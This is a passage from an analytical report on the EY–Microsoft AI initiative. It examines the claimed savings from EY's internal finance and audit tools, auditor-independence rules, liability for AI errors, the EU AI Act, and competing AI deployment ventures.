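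The AI agent came later. Microsoft did not mention an agent in 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2025 it attributed the shorter lead times to real-time data entry, and the lower costs to faster processing and saved licence fees. It described the agent as an addition that guides employees through each stage and helps them upload entries in bulk. In Microsoft's example, submitting 20 journals (sets of ledger entries) for approval might take 15 minutes in the app and less than one minute with the agent.

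With the agent, someone who submits 20 journals every working day would save about 50 hours a year. But 14 minutes is only 0.5% of two days, so the agent can't explain much of the 95%. It also hadn't reached all of EY's offices by November 2025, when several countries were still asking for it in their versions of PowerPost.

EY's sentence in the May release is therefore misleading, because it mentions the agents directly before the results and most readers would credit the agents for them. A client whose accountants still email each other spreadsheets could gain a lot from an app like PowerPost, with or without an agent. But if a client already handles approvals inside its accounting system, it has probably had most of that gain, and EY's figures don't measure how much an agent would add.

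The same team built PowerSync, which compares what EY's member firms owe one another. The team gave the app to 500 users within two and a half months, and EY's global accounting lead said they could finish the work about two months earlier than ever before. Microsoft again described automatic data imports, matching and a chat function. Using AI to resolve disputes between the firms was still an idea.

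### PowerMatch and the 230,000 hours

EY left its best-documented result, from PowerMatch, out of the May release. PowerMatch works out which invoice a client has paid and clears the payment by recording that invoice as settled. EY receives about 1.5 million client payments a year, and many don't match a single invoice exactly. For example, a client may pay three invoices in one transfer, or only part of one.

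SAP could match and clear 30% of EY's customer payments by itself, according to Microsoft's *EY uses Power Platform to automate customer payment processing*. For each remaining payment, staff spent 7 to 30 minutes finding the invoice and another 4 to 25 minutes clearing the payment.

PowerMatch uses AI for one part of this job. Clients often email a notice of what they are paying for, and an AI model extracts the key details. A program then applies 14 steps of fixed rules to find the matching invoices. PowerMatch is not an AI agent, because these rules determine the match. If the program finds a match with high certainty, PowerMatch clears the payment in SAP. If several invoices could fit, it shows them to an employee, who can resolve the match with four clicks in no more than two minutes.

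The table shows what changed. It assumes that the hardest 5% of payments still take as long as they used to.

| How EY handles the payment | Share before | Share with PowerMatch | Payments a year with PowerMatch | Staff time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software matches and clears it | 30% | 80% | 1,200,000 | None |
| Software matches it, staff clear it | None reported | 15% | 225,000 | Up to 2 minutes |
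| Staff match and clear it | 70% | 5% | 75,000 | 11 to 55 minutes |

EY expects PowerMatch to save about 230,000 hours a year once all its offices use it. That is about 18 minutes for each of the 750,000 payments that staff no longer handle, or the work of about 128 full-time employees at 1,800 hours a year each.

The handling times provide a check on EY's estimate. Before PowerMatch, staff handled 1.05 million payments a year at 11 to 55 minutes each, or between 192,500 and 962,500 hours in total. On the table's assumptions, about 21,000 to 76,000 hours of work remain, so PowerMatch should save between 171,000 and 886,000 hours. EY's estimate is near the bottom of that range and implies that a payment used to take just under 15 minutes on average, which is believable if most payments were easy and a few were very hard. Using the midpoints of its handling times would have given EY an estimate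 of more than 500,000 hours.

The saving of 230,000 hours is still an estimate, which Microsoft gave when PowerMatch was running only in Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom. EY planned to extend PowerMatch worldwide in phases through 2025, but by that November it had reached only about half of the organisation, where Microsoft put the saving at 120,000 hours a year. That is about half of the original figure, as expected, but EY may simply have halved its earlier estimate. EY could remove the doubt by publishing the hours its payments staff worked before and after adopting PowerMatch.

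The figure for rebookings, which correct payments recorded against the wrong invoice, looks more like a count. EY aimed to cut rebookings by 50%, and by November 2025 it reported an 85% reduction. New staff also learn the job in two days instead of two weeks, mainly because they no longer need SAP training.

PowerMatch looks like a very good investment for EY. Four developers built it in less than four months, which would have cost about $330,000 if a developer costs $250,000 a year. The estimated 230,000 hours of clerks' time saved each year would be worth $9.2 million at $40 an hour. EY also had to pay to connect the app to its other systems and train people in each country, and, as with Copilot, the saved hours are worth money only if EY puts them to use. But the app would probably be worth having even if it saved only a quarter of the estimated hours.

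Much of this depends on EY's size. A client that receives 15,000 payments a year, with the same mix of easy and hard ones, would save 2,300 hours, or $92,000, and would need more than three years to recover $330,000 in development costs. Such a client would do better to buy a finished product. EY and Microsoft plan to turn joint projects into products, which could help if the price is low enough.

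### Reading tax forms

The tax figure comes from a system that reads forms. Before EY can prepare a client's return, someone has to copy numbers from the client's documents into EY's tax software. Most of the complicated forms run to more than 50 pages, and some to nearly 300. They include the K-1, an American form that shows the share of a business's profit each partner has to declare.

EY now uses Azure AI Document Intelligence, a Microsoft service that extracts data from documents, for part of this work. Microsoft (2026) explained how EY trains the service to read a new form. In the usual method, people mark the values on many real examples with labels such as "share of profit" or "tax withheld". The model learns to find the same kinds of values on a form it hasn't seen, even if the scan is crooked or a long address has pushed the text below it down the page. But marking up examples is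 slow, and real tax forms contain confidential data.

EY's staff mark up one page, use generative AI to produce versions of it with invented data, and train the extraction model on these. Melinda Thielbar, chief AI strategist at EY's American firm, said a page that used to take a day now takes about an hour. EY built about 20 models in the project's first year and had 340 new ones in use by January 2026.

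Synthetic forms contain only the variations their maker included, so a model trained on them may miss, for example, figures that a real partnership puts in a footnote. EY therefore also needs to test its models on real forms. Microsoft wrote that the team gets continuous feedback on accuracy without storing client data, but neither company has published the results.

Microsoft also gives the "up to 90%" figure in EY's release, describing it as a reduction in the manual work of entering "many forms". In the same account, Microsoft puts the reduction in manual interventions at 80%. The 90% is a maximum and may apply only to the forms that suit the system best. The 80% looks closer to an overall result, but interventions vary in how much work they take.

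For example, typing 100 values from a form at ten seconds each takes about 17 minutes. If the model gets 80 of them right, the employee has to correct the other 20, which might take 20 seconds each because she must find the right place in the document. She also has to check the 80 correct ones, at three seconds each, because she doesn't know which ones are correct. The form now takes nearly 11 minutes, which is 36% less time. If the model reliably marked the values likely to be wrong, she could skip the rest and save 60%.

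Thielbar called the accuracy "pretty amazing" and added that "state-of-the-art form extraction is actually only around 50 percent". It isn't clear what she was counting, or whether she meant EY's models or the whole field. If she meant forms without a single mistake, 50% could be a good result, because a model that reads each value correctly 99% of the time will get all 70 values on a form right about half the time.

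The system is also much smaller than EY's phrase "Global Tax Platform" suggests. Microsoft calls it GTP-FS, where FS probably stands for financial services, and the people Microsoft quotes work for EY's American firm. By January, EY had processed about 16,000 federal and state forms, totaling 200,000 pages. Even at ten minutes a page, typing them would take about 33,000 hours, a seventh of what EY expects PowerMatch to save every year. Copying numbers is also only the first step in preparing a return. If it is a tenth of the work, cutting it by 90% shortens the whole job by 9%.

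The bigger benefit may be speed. Thielbar said a new client can send in its forms and last year's taxes and be ready in a couple of days, instead of the few weeks it used to take. Tax season may last only three months, so this gives the advisers more time for the parts of the return that need judgement.

### What the audit agents do

EY launched AI agents in its audit software, EY Canvas, on 7 April 2026. At first, they mostly handled the office work around an audit, according to Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits*. They could assign tasks, request information, draft review notes, and find and summarise accounting and auditing rules.

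Agents could also gather everything an audit team had concluded about one subject. If a manufacturer is in dispute with a large customer, its auditors may discuss the case in their work on sales, unpaid invoices and legal claims. An agent can bring these passages together, so that the partner reviewing the audit notices if one colleague expects the customer to pay and another doesn't.

EY planned more ambitious uses for later in the year, such as comparing documents with outside evidence and helping to draft standard audit papers. It expects the agents to support all audit activities by 2028. Marc Jeshonneck, who leads the transformation of EY's audit business, told Accounting Today that people would still be responsible for decisions, review the agents' output and challenge anomalies.

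In May EY listed the agents among its achievements as Client Zero, citing 130,000 audit staff and 160,000 audits. These figures measure reach, and would be the same for any tool EY added to Canvas at that time. They don't show how many auditors used an agent, how much time it saved them or whether they found more errors in their clients' accounts. In April EY also said that Canvas processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year, an average of nearly nine million per audit. That volume shows why auditors need software, but it doesn't measure what the agents do with the data.

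The scale of EY's own rollout is relevant because EY and Microsoft are selling the move from pilots to full deployment. EY tested the agents, built them into a program its auditors already used, and released them worldwide. Many companies have failed to get that far. A client can take this as evidence that EY knows how to deploy a system, though the client still has no evidence of what EY gained from doing so.

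### What audit inspections can and can't tell

EY has pointed to better inspection results in the United States, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) examines a selection of each large firm's audits every year. The board looks for audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) found this problem in 3 of 64 audits (5%), down from 18 of 64 a year earlier and 22 of 59 the year before that.

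EY told CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, that the improvement was the "direct result" of its American firm's $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI. But Richard Jackson, the technology chief of EY's audit business in the Americas, said in the same article that this meant "traditional AI". The firm began to introduce generative AI and agents only in 2026, and most of the inspected audits covered financial years that ended in 2024, so these newer tools had no part in the result.

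It is also uncertain how much EY's auditing improved. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year, because it chooses most audits for their risk and the mix changes. All of the Big Four improved at the same time. Their combined rate fell from 20% to 8%, and Deloitte matched EY's 5%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000, and argues that a more lenient regulator might explain it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post suggests that firms may have persuaded the board or the Commission to remove some findings, but concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process.

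EY's American firm says in *Our commitment to audit quality* that it expects to sustain its results in the 2026 inspection. If that inspection follows the same calendar, it will mostly cover accounts for 2025, and auditors had finished many of those audits before the agents arrived in April. The 2027 inspection should be the first to include many audits in which agents took part. The PCAOB published its 2025 results in August 2026, so the 2027 results may not be public until 2028. A low deficiency rate wouldn't show that the agents caused it, because EY has also changed its training, pay and audit procedures.

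The *Thematic Review* (2025) by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how the six largest firms, including EY, approve and monitor automated audit tools. None formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality, though the FRC noted that firms sometimes consider the tools when they investigate the causes of a poor audit. The firms mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically to manage its licences. EY's figure of 160,000 audits is also a measure of use. The firms supplied this evidence in 2024, so EY may have improved its monitoring since.

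Emily Jefferis, head of audit quality at KPMG's British firm, responded that AI's effect on quality was "a subjective matter", according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). She has a point, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a client's accounts to check the auditor's findings against. But EY could run a fairly objective test by planting 50 errors in old audit files, giving the files to some teams with agents and some without, and counting how many each team finds.

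British inspectors often came across AI that scores transactions for risk or matches them with evidence, but they saw only limited use of generative AI in the past year, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). The FRC expected agents to emerge in audits "in the near future", although EY had announced its global roll-out three months earlier. Both can be true, since inspectors look at completed audits and EY's first agents did mainly administrative work. The FRC now plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI in their audits.

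The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds. The tool's output may be wrong. An auditor may misuse correct output, for instance by treating a summary of a contract as proof that the client delivered the goods. Or the firm's rules may let a tool replace a check that auditing standards require, in which case the audit falls short even if the output is right and everyone follows those rules.

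Agents add a further risk because each step can build on an earlier mistake. For example, a company might make a sale on 2 January but record it in December. If one agent misreads the delivery date as 2 December, a second will find that the sale belongs in the old year, and a third will write that the company recorded its sales correctly. The reviewer then gets a consistent set of papers and will find the error only if she opens the delivery note herself. To reduce such risks, the FRC recommends careful design, testing before release, staff training and human review.

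This does not mean that regulators have found that agents harm audits. The FRC published its guidance eight days before EY's launch, and its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls the guidance the first from any audit regulator. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* explains that the FRC did not write it in response to known failures. The FRC believes the tools could improve audits considerably. In April, IFIAR (2026), the international forum of audit regulators, published a report on audit technology but cautioned that it did not comprehensively assess how effective the tools are.

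By November the FRC was also warning audit firms not to overhype their AI to sell clients additional services, because such sales can threaten an auditor's independence (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

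## Which companies may buy, and who answers for errors

EY can't sell the full service to listed companies whose accounts it audits. Investors rely on an auditor to question management's figures, and EY could hardly question figures from a system it had built. The auditor independence rules therefore exclude some of the large companies that EY and Microsoft most want as clients. They also limit which cloud companies EY can partner with on ventures like this.

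### The American rules

Congress passed the main ban in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. An accounting firm that audits a listed company may not also design or implement that company's financial information systems, keep its books, perform management functions or provide several other services. The auditor can still sell the company services the Act doesn't ban, such as preparing tax returns, if the directors who oversee the audit, known as the audit committee, approve them in advance.

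The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 2-01 bars an auditor from building or running a system that gathers the data behind an audit client's financial statements or produces figures significant to those statements. The only exception is for systems whose results the auditor can reasonably expect not to audit, and few finance systems would qualify. The rule also covers an auditor's associated firms abroad, so EY's Japanese firm can't build such a system for a company that EY's American firm audits.

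Rule 2-01 also bars an auditor from having a direct business relationship, or a material indirect one, with a company it audits. The auditor may still provide professional services to the company and buy its products as an ordinary customer. A witness once told an SEC judge that without the second exception, the auditor of the A&P grocery chain couldn't have bought a loaf of bread there. The SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance", so an auditor can break the rule even if its audit was honest and correct.

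### The PeopleSoft case

EY broke these rules in the 1990s through its work with PeopleSoft, which made human resources and finance software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2004), a decision by administrative judge Brenda Murray, describes the case. EY earned about $1.7 million from auditing PeopleSoft's accounts for 1994 to 1999. Over roughly the same period, it earned about $425 million from installing PeopleSoft's software for other companies.

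The two companies also had a joint product. EY owned a program that handled taxes for employees working abroad, and used PeopleSoft's development tools to build a version that ran inside PeopleSoft's software. PeopleSoft received 15% of each new licence fee, with a guaranteed minimum of $300,000. EY licensed only three copies, but this did not excuse it, because in 1989 the SEC had refused to make an exception for small joint ventures of this kind. EY argued that it was only a customer for the tools. Murray disagreed, because EY had passed PeopleSoft's technology on to others in a new product. EY's independence expert had approved the deal after two or three phone calls of about 20 minutes each, without reading the contract.

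The installation work was harder to judge. The SEC had said in 1989 that an auditor and a company it audits could serve the same customer under separate contracts, and Murray accepted that EY needed an agreement with PeopleSoft to install its software. But she found that EY went too far in winning the work. The two sales forces shared confidential customer information and chose hospitals to target together. In January 1999 a PeopleSoft manager told her sales staff that EY had to help close seven to ten health care deals within 45 days to reach its targets.

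EY said the rules were vague, other installers worked with PeopleSoft in the same way, and no investor had complained. Murray answered that the other installers were not PeopleSoft's auditor and that investors had never seen the internal emails. Her test was whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would trust EY to be impartial.

She barred EY from taking new listed audit clients for six months and ordered it to repay $1,686,500 in audit fees, plus interest. EY also had to hire an independent consultant to review its compliance. The decision became final on 26 April 2004, according to an SEC letter. EY called the sanctions harsh but did not appeal, Carlino reported in *E&Y won't challenge client ban*.

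During the PeopleSoft years, EY's consultants circulated an informal list of things they could not do with a company EY audited. They could not market jointly, visit several potential customers together, print the two logos side by side or speak of an "alliance". EY does not audit Microsoft, so the two companies can have an alliance, announce their projects together and send joint teams to clients, as they now do.

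### Who audits the cloud suppliers

Deloitte is Microsoft's independent auditor, according to Microsoft's investor pages. Microsoft asked shareholders to ratify Deloitte for the financial year in which the EY initiative began (Microsoft, 2025).

EY audits Microsoft's two main rivals in cloud computing, Amazon and Google. It has been Amazon's auditor since 1996, and Amazon's board has appointed it again for 2026, according to Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, asked its shareholders to ratify EY for the same year in its own *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). EY could therefore form a joint venture like this one with Microsoft, but not with Amazon or Alphabet. Deloitte could not make the same agreement with Microsoft while it remains Microsoft's auditor.

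Amazon's fees show how little a company may buy from its auditor beyond the audit and related work. Amazon paid EY $59.3 million for 2025, including $47.3 million for the audit and $11.7 million for closely related work. It bought no tax services and spent only $300,000 on everything else.

EY can still sign a separate contract to help a client that uses Amazon's or Google's cloud, if it avoids the kind of joint selling it did with PeopleSoft. But EY can share the profits of a joint product only with Microsoft, which gives it another commercial reason to recommend Microsoft.

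Modern software can make it hard to tell what the rule allows. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, pointed to cases where an accounting firm works with a partner it doesn't audit, and that partner uses one of the firm's audit clients to deliver the service (Sibayan, 2025, *SEC's Chief Accountant Discusses Audit Inspections, Conflict-of-Interest Rule Changes*). Suppose EY and Microsoft build an agent that relies on an AI model running on Amazon's servers. EY has no agreement with Amazon about the agent, but Amazon earns more whenever EY sells it. Whether this breaks the rule would depend on how much money is involved and how closely the three companies work together.

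Hohl has said that the rules may need to change to deal with such relationships (Gibson Dunn, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025*, 2026), but he denies wanting to weaken the rules (Ho, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, 2026). His staff will first update their published answers to common questions and work with the PCAOB on its standards. The SEC won't propose new rules of its own before 2027, if at all (Center for Audit Quality, *Conversation with SEC Leaders*, 2026). The initiative's first American clients are therefore buying under the present rules.

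### The rules in the EU and Britain

The EU's Audit Regulation of 2014 has a similar ban for listed companies, banks and insurers. The auditor of such a company and the other firms in the auditor's network may not design or implement the company's financial IT systems or its internal controls over financial information. The ban also covers the financial year before the firm's first audit year, so EY can't finish such a system in December and become the auditor in January. The regulation also bans many tax services that American rules allow, and normally limits fees for permitted non-audit services to 70% of the average audit fee over three years.

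Britain's rules are stricter about what an auditor may sell to such companies. The FRC publishes a short list of permitted services, mostly ones required by law or closely related to the audit, and bans everything else. A project to rebuild a finance department around AI agents isn't on the list.

### A manufacturer that EY audits

Suppose the manufacturer with 20,000 invoices a month is listed in New York and EY is its auditor. The table shows what it could buy from EY under American rules.

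| Service from EY | While EY is the auditor | After another firm takes over the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Build or run the invoice agent | No | Yes |
| Charge a share of the savings | No, for any service | Yes |
| Build an agent that schedules machine repairs | Perhaps, with the audit committee's approval | Yes |
| Prepare the American tax return | Usually, with the audit committee's approval | Yes |

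The invoice agent accepts or rejects bills, and the accepted bills go into the company's accounts. If EY built the agent for a company it audits, EY's auditors would have to test their colleagues' work. The auditors can examine the agent during the audit and tell the finance director if it has too much access to the payment system, but the company has to design the fix.

An agent that schedules repairs has less to do with the accounts. But if it also calculated the value of the spare parts in stock, EY would probably have to turn the work down. EY's consultants also couldn't make decisions for the manufacturer's managers, such as which machines to shut down.

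Under the ban, Microsoft could still sell Copilot to the manufacturer and build the agent with another consulting firm that does not audit the company.

The manufacturer could also change its auditor. EY would finish the 2026 audit, the company would notify the SEC that EY was no longer its auditor, and EY could then start work on the agent. But the new auditor has to be independent too. If the company chose KPMG, and KPMG was already installing the company's new accounting system, KPMG would have to give up that project.

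Changing auditors for one agent would rarely make sense. The invoice agent in the earlier example saved about $200,000 a year after running costs. If the new auditors and the company's staff spent an extra 2,000 hours learning each other's work, at $150 an hour, the change would cost $300,000, or a year and a half of savings. Changing makes more sense for a company that plans dozens of agents or is due to change auditors anyway. EU rules generally require listed companies to change auditors after ten years, or up to 20 if they put the audit out to tender.

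Hiring EY as a consultant also narrows a company's later choice of auditor. If EY maintains the invoice agent and Deloitte runs another finance system, only two of the Big Four can bid for the next audit unless the company ends one of those contracts. A large multinational may have no realistic alternative to the Big Four. Ho reports that two members of one company's audit committee, including the chair, complained that the independence rules left them no choice of auditor.

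Nobody outside EY knows how many potential clients the rules exclude. EY carries out about 160,000 audits, but a large corporate group can account for dozens of them, and private companies generally face looser rules.

### Who pays for a mistake

EY and Microsoft promised to share accountability but have not published the terms. Normally, the client answers first to outside parties such as a tax office, a supplier or a job applicant. It can then try to recover its loss from EY or Microsoft under its contracts with them. A company also answers first for its own accounts. Amazon, for example, states that its management has the primary responsibility for preparing its accounts and for the controls behind them. The SEC has no special rule for AI in financial reporting. Ho reports in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that in June 2026 SEC staff were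 considering reminders about appropriate use.

Suppose EY prepares an American company's tax return, and its software records a profit of $1,000,000 as $100,000. At a tax rate of 21%, the company underpays by $189,000. It has to pay that tax when the mistake is found, and usually can't recover it from EY because it would have owed it anyway. A 20% penalty and a year's interest at 7% would add about $51,000. If EY was careless, it might have to pay that extra amount, up to any limit in the contract.

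A payment error can involve all three parties. Suppose Microsoft replaces the AI model behind the manufacturer's invoice agent, and the agent starts approving duplicate invoices. Over three months it approves 500 of them, averaging $600 each, and the manufacturer pays $300,000 that it doesn't owe. Suppliers return $200,000, which leaves a loss of $100,000.

Microsoft could say it never promised that the model would be right every time. EY could say the agent worked when it was delivered. Both could point out that the manufacturer had stopped checking a random 2% of the invoices the agent cleared. With about 167 duplicates a month, those checks would have had a 97% chance of sampling at least one duplicate in the first month. The manufacturer would reply that EY should have built a simple duplicate check that didn't depend on the model.

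Even if the manufacturer wins that argument, it may not recover all its losses. Software suppliers often limit their liability to what the customer paid for the product in the previous year, which for this agent is $96,000. Consultants commonly limit theirs to their fee or a multiple of it. The client usually signs with one EY member firm, so it can't assume that the rest of the network will cover a claim.

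Accounting firms may find it harder than other suppliers to treat such a failure as purely technical. HeplerBroom (2026), an American law firm, argues that an accounting firm's professional duty to manage quality includes access controls, outside vendors and training on suspicious payment changes. If the firm neglects these and a security breach follows, a client's lawyers can present the breach as a professional lapse as well as a systems failure.

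Shared accountability would help a client most if EY and Microsoft accepted joint and several liability. The client could then claim its whole loss from either company, and the two would settle their shares between themselves. With separate contracts, the client would have to prove what each company did wrong. Neither company has said which arrangement it offers.

### Hiring decisions and the EU's AI Act

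An employer that rejects someone unlawfully can't escape a discrimination claim by blaming its software. The supplier may be liable as well. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's lawsuit against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

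The EU's AI Act adds specific duties. It generally classes AI as high-risk if a company uses it to filter job applications, assess candidates, decide on promotions or dismissals, or monitor staff performance. An agent that ranks applicants for a job in the manufacturer's Polish office would be high-risk, but one that tells employees how much holiday they have left normally wouldn't.

The Act divides the duties between a system's "provider" and its "deployer", the organisation that uses it. The provider has to manage the risks, use suitable data, document how the system works, make it accurate enough, and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer, as deployer, has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It also has to tell its workers before it introduces the system, and tell applicants when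 the system is involved in decisions about them. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

Under the Act, a company counts as the provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. If EY's consultants use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build the manufacturer a ranking agent called "Manufacturer Recruit", the manufacturer may have to meet both sets of duties, even though it wrote none of the software. Before the work starts, it should settle who will produce the documents and run the tests.

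The EU has postponed the start of the employment duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will be largely exempt until someone significantly changes their design. That exemption may not last long, because agents change often. European data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, and discrimination law applies whatever tool the employer uses.

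### Deloitte's refund in Australia

Deloitte's Australian firm has already had to repay a client over errors that involved AI. In 2025 it delivered a report to the Australian government on a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

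Deloitte admitted that it had used AI in the report, for which it charged about A$440,000, and agreed to repay part of the fee, as CAalley's *International News* noted in a headline. It gave up the final instalment and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure. The government department had licensed the tool, but Deloitte made the repayment because it had been hired to deliver a sound report and had failed to check it. The department said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

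This case was easy to settle because anyone could look up the references and the client could replace the faulty pages. If EY's consultants gave the manufacturer a faulty ranking agent, the agent might reject good applicants for a year before anyone noticed, and refunding the last instalment of the fee would not help those applicants.

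## Competing deployment services, including Microsoft's own

EY and Microsoft announced their initiative amid a rush of similar launches. Between 4 May and 2 July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft each launched a venture that places forward-deployed engineers inside client companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are the American developers of the AI assistants Claude and ChatGPT, respectively. Amazon's venture is part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business and one of the main rivals to Microsoft's Azure.

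| Venture | Announced in 2026 | Money | Staff | Owners or partners | Named clients | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's services company | 4 May | $1.5 billion | Not disclosed | Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, Goldman Sachs and other investors | None at launch | Claude |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | 11 May | Over $4 billion | About 150 at first, hundreds after a second acquisition | OpenAI (majority owner) and 19 partners led by TPG | Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and Supercell, all through an acquired firm | OpenAI's |
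| EY–Microsoft initiative | 21 May | Over $1 billion across five years | Not disclosed | EY and Microsoft | None at launch | Not specified |
| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | 30 June | $1 billion | "Thousands" of engineers | Amazon, with consulting partners | Allen Institute, Cox Automotive, NBA, NFL, Ricoh, Southwest Airlines | Not specified |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | 2 July | $2.5 billion | 6,000 | Microsoft, with partners including EY | London Stock Exchange Group, Land O'Lakes, Unilever, Novo Nordisk | Client's choice, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Microsoft's |

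Most of these figures come from the companies' own announcements. The exception is Anthropic's $1.5 billion, which appears in SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026) but not in Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026).

The sums are hard to compare. OpenAI will spend part of its $4 billion on buying other firms. Amazon's $1 billion covers marketing money, cash and cloud credits as well as engineers, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). Microsoft gave no period for its $2.5 billion. If each of its 6,000 people costs $400,000 a year, the annual total would be $2.4 billion, so the money would last about a year unless client fees or other budgets cover part of the cost. At the same cost per person, the $200 million a year from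 EY and Microsoft would pay for 500 people.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's partners in its venture include private equity firms, which buy companies to improve and resell them, and the consulting firms McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company. The partners bring clients as well as money. OpenAI (2026) reported that they sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. A private equity firm that owns a manufacturer can recommend the venture to the manufacturer's managers and gain from both the fees and the manufacturer's higher value. Those managers may find it awkward to hire EY instead.

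The venture started with about 150 people from Tomoro, an engineering firm that OpenAI agreed to buy, and grew to hundreds of engineers with a second purchase in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). After that deal, it was still choosing its first clients and planned to favour OpenAI's long-standing customers, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, an article on a Chinese business site that cites the Wall Street Journal. The three clients OpenAI named at the launch were Tomoro's clients.

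The same article contains the most specific client result from any of the five ventures' backers. The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer showed its team a different design, in which some AI agents check the output of others. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, but the tool is still wrong one time in five, so an analyst has to check its output. BBVA has a reason to praise the work because it is an investor in the venture. Still, EY and Microsoft offered less evidence at their launch, when they named no client.

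Anthropic's venture is for mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional hospital groups, that can't build such systems themselves. Anthropic says consulting firms will continue to lead this work at the largest companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture with Wall Street*, described the venture as a direct competitor of the world's largest consulting firms. That seems overstated for clients such as multinational banks, but EY and Anthropic's venture could both want a client such as a manufacturer with 20,000 invoices a month.

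On 21 May, the day of the EY–Microsoft announcement, Anthropic's new consulting venture bought Fractional AI, a San Francisco engineering firm, to do its client work. Fractional was to end its 11-month partnership with OpenAI as part of the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). A client that wanted both Fractional's engineers and OpenAI's models would then have to choose between them.

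### Amazon's 45-day projects

AWS offers much shorter visits than Microsoft has promised with EY. *Amazon's AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that AWS planned to send teams to customers for 45 days at a time. AWS charges a fixed price that depends on results, not hours. It says AI agents speed up every stage of the engineers' work and cut projects from months to days.

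That is optimistic for a payments office. If the manufacturer's security department takes six weeks to approve access to the order system, only three of the 45 days remain. AWS can probably move faster when a client's data is already in its cloud, or when the product is new and touches few old systems. Amazon says the National Football League, for example, launched AI products for fans within weeks.

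AWS also promises that customers will be able to run their systems alone afterwards. The client's programmers first watch Amazon's engineers, then build alongside them, then take over. Amazon stores what its engineers learn about the business in software in the client's own AWS account, so that knowledge remains when they leave, but the client would still find it hard to do without Amazon's cloud.

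Millward reported that consulting firms can take part in two ways. They can add their own people to an AWS team, or they can lead the project with AWS engineers on their own team and keep the rights to the methods they develop. The second arrangement resembles the EY–Microsoft teams. EY would probably have to stay out of both because it audits Amazon.

### Microsoft Frontier Company

Microsoft launched its own venture, Microsoft Frontier Company, six weeks after the EY announcement. Despite its name, it is a division of Microsoft. Its president, Rodrigo Kede Lima, previously ran Microsoft's business in Asia. Althoff said the division's 6,000 "industry and engineering experts" would design AI systems with customers, put them into use and keep improving them.

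Many of these people apparently already worked for Microsoft, in its consulting arm and elsewhere. The 6,000 include cloud architects and salespeople, according to *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’* (Foley, 2026). Four days after the launch, Microsoft announced about 4,800 job cuts, mostly in its Xbox games business and commercial sales. About 2,600 other American employees had accepted voluntary retirement. Microsoft may therefore have gained far fewer than 6,000 new people for client projects, which would also limit how much new competition EY faces.

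Microsoft had reasons to act quickly. *Microsoft's next big bet isn't on a model* (Estrada and Herrera, 2026) reported that the company's shares had fallen by about 20% in a year and that investors feared Anthropic, OpenAI and others would take business from its traditional software.

One of the division's slogans is "No Pilots. Scale from Day One." This goes further than the EY initiative, which promises to move clients beyond pilots. It is poor advice if a client takes it literally, because a pilot can show that an agent isn't worth building, and clients have an interest in finding that out even though suppliers have little.

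Microsoft's main example is the London Stock Exchange Group. Engineers added AI to Workspace, the program through which the group sells financial data, so that finance professionals can ask complex questions and get answers from both tables and documents. Microsoft said the approach was already "delivering measurable outcomes" at its four named clients, but gave no measurements.

### Whether Microsoft competes with EY

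EY's chief executive said in May that Microsoft would bring engineering and EY "deep industry knowledge and change management capabilities". In July, Althoff said the Frontier Company would offer engineering along with "deep industry knowledge, change management and continuous improvement experience", which closely matches the wording used for EY's contribution. A client comparing the two announcements could reasonably ask what it would be paying EY for.

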